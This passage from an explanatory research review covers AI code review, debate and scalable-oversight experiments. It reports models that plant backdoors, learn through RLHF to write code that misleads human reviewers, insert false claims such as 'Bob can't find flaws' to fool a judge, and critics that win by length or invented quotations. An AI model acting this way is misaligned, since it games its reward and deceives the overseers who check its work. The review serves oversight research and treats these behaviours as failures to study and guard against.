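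The amount of code reviewed at once mattered more. In a test with Haiku 4.5, the researchers placed 24 ordinary changes around each attack. The three tools caught 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed one change at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed everything together. In a separate test, hiding the project's earlier changes from the reviewers lowered detection by 4 to 11 points. For the 4,000-line change, these results suggest giving the reviewer small pieces and letting it look up the rest of the code. The figures don't show how many harmless changes the reviewers would also have flagged.

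A reviewer can find the right lines and still miss the attack. In one case, a reviewer correctly described both parts of an attack but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and reported no problem. A second model might have pointed out what the two parts made possible together, but Wang and colleagues did not test debate.

A reviewer can also reject a dangerous change for the wrong reason. A dishonest author can then fix the harmless fault the reviewer named and resubmit the change with the backdoor intact. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers reject a change without identifying its real flaw. They compared CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, which proposes possible vulnerabilities and then checks each against the code.

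On 31 vulnerable changes, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the real flaw in only 16. PRGuard, using a DeepSeek model, blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22. The difference was largest in the 14 cases where the code lacked a necessary check. Both systems blocked nine of these, so they would look equally good if only verdicts were counted, but CodeRabbit identified the flaw in three and PRGuard in nine.

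The comparison may favour PRGuard, because a version of it using another model first found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. The other 19 came from incomplete security fixes in real projects. None of the 31 tests how well reviewers handle an author who is trying to hide a flaw.

### Code written to be easier to check

A team can require the author to write code in which a backdoor is easier to see, instead of improving the reviewer. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, tested this with two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines that behaved the same way before the backdoors were added.

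Automatic checks enforced stricter rules in the constrained version. For example, functions had to declare precisely what kinds of data they accepted and returned, and much of the data could not change after the program created it. The calculation code was separate from the code that dealt with files and other outside systems. Each module, or file of related code, listed the rules its functions had to follow. In some trials, a 200-line tool also showed descriptions of the other code a function used to the reviewer.

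Winninger designed 11 backdoors and had Claude Opus 4.6 add them to the program. None of them made the ordinary tests fail. Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model, reviewed the code alone, one function at a time. It read each function several times, each time with a different question, such as whether the function did what its description said. In one further pass, it looked for anything malicious.

The next table shows how many backdoors the reviewer caught, grouped by how much of the program each one involved.

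| Version of the program | Local (4) | Several files (3) | Rule for one module (1) | Rule for the whole program (3) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Unconstrained, with tool | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Constrained | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Constrained, with tool | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

Recall rose from 54.5% to 90.9% because the reviewer caught four more backdoors. Three of them broke a rule that applied to the whole program, and the fourth involved several files. The reviewer caught three of the four local backdoors with or without the constraints and the tool. This fits the idea that a widely spread flaw is hard to point to, and that a reviewer needs help to see how its parts are connected.

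The improvement could be due to chance. With the constraints and the tool, the reviewer caught four backdoors that it missed without them, and missed none that it caught without them. If the constraints and the tool made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about 12.5% of the time. Each backdoor changes recall by nine points, so the recall percentages are imprecise.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the structure of the code. According to one passage in the paper, the reviewer of the unconstrained version received the program's rules in separate documents, but according to another, it saw only the function's code when it had no tool. The second account better fits the amount of text per function, which averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 6,000 for the constrained version with the tool. If it is correct, the reviewer missed some backdoors partly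 because it did not have the rules they broke. The reviewer also checked functions against their module's rules in an extra pass, but only if the module listed any.

The stated rules may also have caused some false alarms. Precision fell to 88.9% when the reviewer had the constrained code without the tool. Winninger suspects that the reviewer invented rules for harmless functions. With the tool, precision recovered to 95.7%.

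The reviewer's method could reverse the result. In an earlier trial with eight backdoors, the reviewer read each function once, with a single prompt, and caught five in the unconstrained program but only four in the constrained program with the tool. When it went over the constrained code several times with different questions, it caught seven of the same eight.

According to Winninger, the small model tended to stop after the first problem it noticed, and the extra text made it stop sooner. In one function that contained four backdoors, the model reported one finding after a single reading and eight after several. More information about the code may therefore help only if the reviewer has a procedure that makes it keep looking.

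Winninger calls the experiment preliminary and plans to test larger reviewers and more realistic backdoors. The experiment also did not test how well a strong model could plant backdoors of its own design. An author that knew the rules might look for a backdoor that breaks none of them.

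## What leads judges astray, and what helps them?

A critic can identify the faulty line and still lose if the judge misreads the objection or trusts the author more. In the experiments on visible code, some model judges summarised the critic's report instead of checking it. Human judges have weaknesses too, and a model can learn to exploit them even if nobody trains it to deceive.

### Wrong programs that pass a quick review

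*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's work. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model that imitates their ratings.

The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train such a model, so they watched reviewers work and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward correlated with a reviewer's verdicts almost as well as another reviewer's verdicts did (0.59 versus 0.63).

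Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run tests, and did not know which version they were judging. Training barely improved the programs, but the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On problems the model got wrong both times, false acceptances rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

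The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more mistakes. With so few reviewers, the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wrong programs written before training usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but those written after training could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier one failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers relied on tests instead of following the logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

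The weak reward seems to be the cause, because a model trained on the full test set wrote better programs and misled reviewers far less often. The experiment tests training on human approval only indirectly, since the reward for programs came from tests. But Wen and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about long texts, using rewards learned from human judgements. False acceptances on this task rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

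They also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write backdoored code, but did little better than chance on the misleading programs. A detector that catches planted backdoors may therefore miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. A critic that searches for unusual inputs might help where a reviewer's own quick tests fail, but the experiment did not include one.

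### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

More time and internet access do not necessarily help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first estimated the chance that each answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and estimated again.

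Half of the participants also received six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The questions made no significant difference, as participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all its answers without doing any research would have done at least as well.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

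Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have found one in a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 15% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding nothing should then raise the chance only to 77%. Similarly, an engineer reviewing 4,000 lines of code learns little from finding no bug if the review would probably have missed one.

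For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better guidance, or reviewers who know the subject, might produce a different result.

An earlier experiment with 192 people was closer to debate. Everyone could question a model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Participants were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% without, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. According to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in open debates with model judges.

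These results differ from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people were more often right after short conversations than after long ones. The participants may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's word on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does, and it doesn't require the person to notice a bad argument.

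### People and models judging debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured judges' opinions before and after a debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. A judge first chose the statement that seemed true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge chose again.

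The researchers divided the 507 human participants among five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. Each participant saw only one exchange. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people in each began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The consultants argued for the false statement half the time.

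The table gives the share of judges who chose the true statement. The models in it received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
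| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The paper's title claims more than these results support. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma got significantly worse, and the changes for the other four models were not statistically significant. Most of the models also had little room to improve, because they probably knew many of the facts from their training. Even after losing accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were, so people may gain more from a debate than models do and still be worse judges of it.

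The gain for people is also less certain than it looks. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. If the first answers were mostly guesses, this group guessed unusually badly, and its accuracy would probably have risen towards 50% even after an uninformative debate. The final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. It is nine points higher than the result for consultancy, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

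Confidence was a less reliable sign of being right here than in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% for equally confident judges in the hidden-story debates. A reviewing team that wants to rely on a confidence threshold should therefore measure how often judges who meet it are right on the team's own kind of work.

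None of the statements were about code, and no outside experts checked them. The debaters were not much stronger than some of the model judges, and the questions tested specialist knowledge more than long chains of reasoning.

### A fact check that helps the wrong side

In an experiment from April 2026, letting the judge check some of the debaters' claims made its verdicts worse. The researcher had a model write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times, with one copy arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong answer.

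The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could pick a claim from the debate and ask another model whether the text supported it. That model was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
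| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them. In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the checker had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. For example, one honest debater claimed that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no". The judge then doubted the rest of the honest debater's case.

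The smaller judge more often made a different mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it chose a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater was right.

Part of the problem was a poor checker, which better instructions might fix. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but 39 debates are too few to show that 20 questions are better than none. The debaters were also weak by current standards, and the descriptions were short. Still, the results suggest that a judge with few checks should use them on claims that would change the verdict if false.

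### More judges

A team could also combine the verdicts of several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined individual people's answers into votes weighted by confidence. The share of correct group verdicts rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

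Discussion was sometimes harmful when the judges were copies of one model. The researchers created disagreement by instructing some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When panels of three had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels that did not have to agree, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held a wrong answer. The reviewing agents in Qiu and Gill's experiment reached false agreement in a similar way.

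Panels of seven judges built from different models did better, and their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of backgrounds helped. For a reviewing team, the safest lesson is to collect each judge's verdict before the judges see one another's.

### Experts who may change their minds

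In the code debates of Elasky and colleagues, neither side could withdraw a mistaken claim. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that encourages both sides to do so. Two expert models start with different answers. In each turn, they look for the point their disagreement depends on (the crux), update their beliefs, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

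The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts disagreed and one of them was right. The table shows how often the verdict was correct, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In "separate advice", the judge read both experts' arguments, but the experts did not see each other's.

| Experts | Judge alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Better expert alone |
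|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But debate was a weak baseline here, since tossing a coin to choose between the experts' answers would have been right half the time. On average, a team that knew which expert was better would have done slightly better by always trusting that expert than by using Disagreement Resolution. With the first pair of experts, even separate advice worked better than Disagreement Resolution.

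The judge also had almost no influence. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. In Disagreement Resolution, then, two strong models mostly settle on an answer between themselves and the judge approves it. When they settle on the wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge no longer sees a dispute that might prompt a closer look.

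The experts stated nearly as much confidence when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence would not have warned the judge. The researchers scored confidence by its squared distance from the truth, counting "high" as 0.75. A model that always states high confidence would score (1 − 0.75)² = 0.06 when it is right and 0.75² = 0.56 when it is wrong. The experts' measured scores were close to these, at about 0.1 and 0.5.

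Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with Disagreement Resolution, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both experts are trying to find the truth. An author hiding a backdoor could use the search for agreement to talk the critic out of a correct objection, so the procedure is better suited to honest mistakes.

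### Checks with a known chance of error

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a reviewer should accept a claim only because it has passed checks. Each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. The reviewer accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or if time runs out first. The model's explanations can help the reviewer decide what to look at, but they don't count as evidence, however persuasive they are.

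Suppose a model claims that a large table of numbers *C* is the product of two other tables, *A* and *B*. Multiplying them by hand would take too long. Instead, the reviewer can choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones, calculate *A*(*Br*), and compare it with *Cr*. If even one number in *C* is wrong, at least half of the possible columns reveal a difference. A wrong table therefore passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and passes *n* independent checks with a probability of at most

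(1/2)ⁿ

That is 25% after two checks, 3.1% after five and 0.1% after ten.

The calculation fails if the checks are not separate. A reviewer who uses the same column five times learns nothing after the first check, so the limit stays at 50%. If the model can predict the columns, it may be able to prepare a wrong table that passes every time. The limits can be multiplied as long as the 50% limit holds for each new check whatever happened in the earlier ones, which is a weaker condition than independence.

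The reviewer's own mistakes matter in the same way. If a reviewer does a check correctly with probability *c*, and a false claim passes a correct check with probability at most *q*, the limit for one check becomes

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a reviewer independently makes a mistake on 10% of checks, and a mistake always lets the claim pass. With *q* = 1/2, a false claim passes one check at most 55% of the time and all five checks at most 0.55⁵, or 5.0%, of the time. If instead 10% of reviewers have misunderstood the method and get every check wrong, a false claim passes all five checks up to 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/2)⁵, or 12.8%, of the time. More checks cannot bring this limit below 10%. The ten agents that endorsed the same false OpenSSL report had this problem.

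Extra checks also make the reviewer more likely to reject a true claim. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the reviewer checks correctly 99% of the time, a true claim's guaranteed minimum chance of passing is 90.4% with five checks and 81.8% with ten.

The paper compares five such checks with multiplying the tables once in full. For the same total effort, the five checks accept a wrong table less than 5% of the time, while a reviewer doing the full multiplication could make a mistake and accept one 6.2% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and no people took part. In simulations with a second model as the reviewer, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for only some pairs of models.

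A reviewer can also follow up on suspicions, as long as some checks remain random. If each check has a 50% chance of being random, the guaranteed limit per check rises from 50% to 75%, and the reviewer needs 11 checks instead of five to bring the combined limit below 5%.

The method works well for multiplication, because one wrong number affects at least half of all possible checks, but badly for finding one faulty line in a 4,000-line change. A reviewer drawing lines at random, with repeats allowed, would need about 12,000 draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, so reading the whole change would be quicker.

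## What happens when authors and critics are trained against the judge?

A judge that does well in a one-off test may do badly as a source of rewards. Suppose a judge passes 20% of ordinary wrong solutions, but 90% of wrong solutions that claim someone has already checked them. If only one wrong solution in 100 makes this claim, the judge passes 20.7% of wrong solutions, and a test would hardly reveal the weakness. But if the judge's verdicts become the author's reward, training favours solutions that make the claim. Once 90% of wrong solutions make it, the judge passes 83% of all wrong solutions. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

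Most of the debate experiments so far used models not trained to win. An earlier exception is *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which models practised debating against themselves on the hidden-story questions. The researchers assigned each debater an answer, so the experiment could show whether training improves verdicts, but not whether it improves an author's own answers.

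### One model as author and critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of that second question. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both author and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training. The author and critic split a reward of one in proportion to the judge's votes.

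The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used the problems' known final answers only to measure progress. The judge alone solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The model learned to write solutions from about half of each training batch and to criticise them from the other half. In both roles, it could reason privately before writing the text that the judge would see. The researchers compared this method with training on the judge's verdict without a critic, and with training on the true answers.

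| Source of the author's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers serves as an approximate upper limit. Debate closed this share of the gap between the other two methods:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% figure is rough because only one run used the true answers. The 95% interval for that run's peak extends down to 75.85%, at which debate would have closed 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had a higher peak than the judge alone. They acknowledge that this probability is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

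### Why the steadier judge matters more

Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell during training, while the author's reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A team needs true answers to tell when accuracy has peaked, so it could easily train too long on tasks without an answer key, where debate would be most useful. With a critic, it would lose much less accuracy by doing so.

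Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right solutions and *d* wrong ones, then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 540 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones. The author's average reward is 0.62 and the judge's MCC is 0.71. If the author then learns to fool the judge without getting any better at mathematics, so that the judge accepts 590 right solutions and 320 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.91 while the MCC falls to 0.31. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

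Some of that difference may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the author's solutions. An author that learns more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge's performance stable.

### What the author learned without a critic

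The author trained only on the judge's verdict began to write comments as if it were the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem from late in training, a boss places nine letters one by one on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

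The author assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. It then counted the 2⁷ = 128 ways that letters 1 to 7 could each be typed or untyped. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 may be in any of *k* + 1 places in the order or already typed, which makes *k* + 2 possibilities. Adding these over all 128 cases gives 704.

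The researchers call the critic Bob. The author's solution included the line "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic had taken part, and ended by repeating that the answer was easy and correct. The judge retraced the argument, accepted the assumption about letter 9 and passed the solution.

Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems. The author's reward on new problems stayed close to its reward on the training problems when the judge set the reward, but the gap was much larger when the reward came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Even a few training tasks with an exploitable judge could therefore have a large effect on a model's behaviour on other tasks.

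### The critic that won almost every time

A critic can hack the judge too. In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the author's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so training does little to favour right ones.

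The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can fit its objections to the solution, while the author has to write a solution that holds up against objections it hasn't seen.

The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the author had found the minimum of an expression at a value that the variables could never reach. The critic named the value and explained that an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root there, and the judge rejected the solution.

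A short critique was enough for the 4,000-line change because the flaw was in one place. A critic could report the faulty path check in about 20 words, including the path `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` that gets through. A backdoor spread over three files takes more words to explain. The 150-word limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so a critic could still search for as long as it needed. But if the critic can't make the flaw clear within the limit, the author may be rewarded for flawed code, and training could then favour flaws that take many words to explain.

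Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may keep out substantive objections. They expect critics to hack the judge unless something restricts them, and they are looking for restrictions with fewer drawbacks. For code, a critic might attach a failing test to a short explanation. The experiment did not test this option because nobody in it could run code.

### A critic told to be honest

Most of the critics had instructions to act as an "Honest Broker", which meant confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned no reward. They pointed out real gaps in the author's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

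Kenton and colleagues are less concerned about misleading critics than someone choosing a review tool would be. They want to train a better author, and after training they use only the author's first answer and discard the critic. A misleading critic is acceptable to them as long as the author improves, but an engineer who reads the critic's comments needs them to be true.

Rewards also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the researchers told the author to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. The researchers call this a mild test, and it gives limited reassurance about planted backdoors, because an instruction is easier to train away than a goal the model has learned. Debate also depends on both models trying to win, and the researchers warn that already misaligned models could cooperate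 to fool the judge.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the author and rewarded the critic using the true answers, to test whether the critic would do better. It learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for its own verdict, but learned only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

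### Rebuttals with a weaker judge

Letting the author reply to the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge. This matches the results for untrained models on code. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words.

With this judge, debate with a rebuttal gave the steadiest verdicts and the best accuracy, followed by a single critique and then the judge alone. With the rebuttal, this judge was almost as accurate as the ordinary judge was with a single critique, so an extra round can make up for some of the judge's weakness.

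The speeches were not much better. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. The author's rebuttal used capital letters and made accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, perhaps because the author could point out the critic's fabrications. Adding the rebuttal also reduced the share of each batch used to train the author's first answer from a half to about a third, so slower learning may again explain some of the steadiness.

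Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than the ordinary judge alone. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the author learned to exploit its preferences even faster. In the other, the author had to write its solution in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

All of these results come from mathematics with a checkable final answer. Kenton and colleagues name summaries of long documents and records of a coding agent's work as tasks that need debate, but they have not yet trained on either. On such tasks, a persuasive but false objection may be harder to tell from a true one. But final answers may also make the judge's work harder. A flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle whether the final answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In code review, one confirmed flaw can be enough to settle the verdict.

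### When judges reject more and more correct work

In 2026, another team trained debaters on competition mathematics and got a less encouraging result for the judge. The author and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the author replied and the critic spoke last.

With the weaker judge, the author's accuracy rose more in both kinds of debate than with the judge alone, but less than with the true answers. In the longer version, however, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and attack it in the last, when the author could no longer reply.

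The author could keep improving because training compared several solutions to the same problem and favoured those that scored above their average. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average, but a project that used the same judge to review finished work would reject 80% of the correct solutions. So an author's progress during training is poor evidence that the judge's verdicts are reliable.

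Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this experiment could already solve most of its problems, and that they had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Critiques could also be several times longer than 150 words, which may have given the critic more room to mislead the judge. The team ran each method only once. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods gave similar accuracy. The team suggests penalising a critic when the author can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides write their last speeches at the same time.

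Rewards designed to fit the theory can also fail. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models with prover-estimator debate on long-text reasoning problems with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Does the critic need training?

Because training runs are expensive, the scalable-oversight team at Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute in 2026 that left the models unchanged. The team collected 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a judge score the results. It then simulated a better-trained author by favouring the solutions that scored well, and a better-trained critic by favouring the critiques that lowered scores the most.

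If the team draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom is

(*k* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite is kept 18.3% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw.

The tests included ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as author and critic and Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. When the judge scored the programs alone, selecting for high scores lowered the accuracy of the selected programs. With a critique, the same selection raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. The critique and rebuttal also improved accuracy on puzzles, but the rebuttal lowered it on formal proofs.

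Favouring the most damaging critiques made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critics were better at finding inputs that made a program fail. In a follow-up comment, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques usually helped much more than picking the strongest one.

One of the programming problems shows that a convincing counterexample may prove little. A point starts at the centre of a star with *N* arms of length *M* and moves at random. The program must calculate the average number of steps the point takes to visit every position. The author guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from a single sample. It gives 6 for two arms of length 1.

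A weak critic tried this case, also calculated 6, and concluded that the formula was right for it. The judge gave the author a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge lowered the author's chance to zero. The true answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The stronger critic had chosen a valid counterexample and convinced the judge despite miscalculating its value.

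The experiment can't settle whether critics need training. Its main tests covered only 28 selected problems, the debaters had no private reasoning, and selecting from existing answers can't produce a new trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues concluded that critics do need training, after preliminary runs in which the judge did no better with fixed critics than alone. An author in a long training run has time to adapt to a fixed critic, which may explain the difference.

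*RLAC* (2025) describes this kind of adaptation in training on code. The critic proposes a test that the program might fail, an outside checker determines whether it does, and the critic and author learn together. When the critic did not learn, its tests became minor variations of earlier ones, and the author avoided detection by simplifying its output instead of fixing bugs. The author's programs passed on the first attempt 92.1% of the time, and 93.3% when the critic also learned. The improvement is small. The method also avoids the hardest part of debate, because the critic has no judge to persuade, and it works only for flaws that the outside checker can confirm.

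### Training the judge as well

In all the debate experiments above, the judge stayed the same while the models learned its weaknesses. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the judge too. They wanted authors to write solutions that a less capable reader could check.

A model was first trained only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

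In their alternative, one model plays both a "helpful" author that tries to write correct solutions and a "sneaky" author that tries to write wrong ones. Both must convince a small judge. In each round, the researchers train a new judge on examples from earlier rounds to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then train the author model against it.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A helpful author gains 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average and loses 0.8 for a wrong one with the same score. A sneaky author gets the reverse. Any solution that scores below average earns −1, so both kinds of author have to be convincing.

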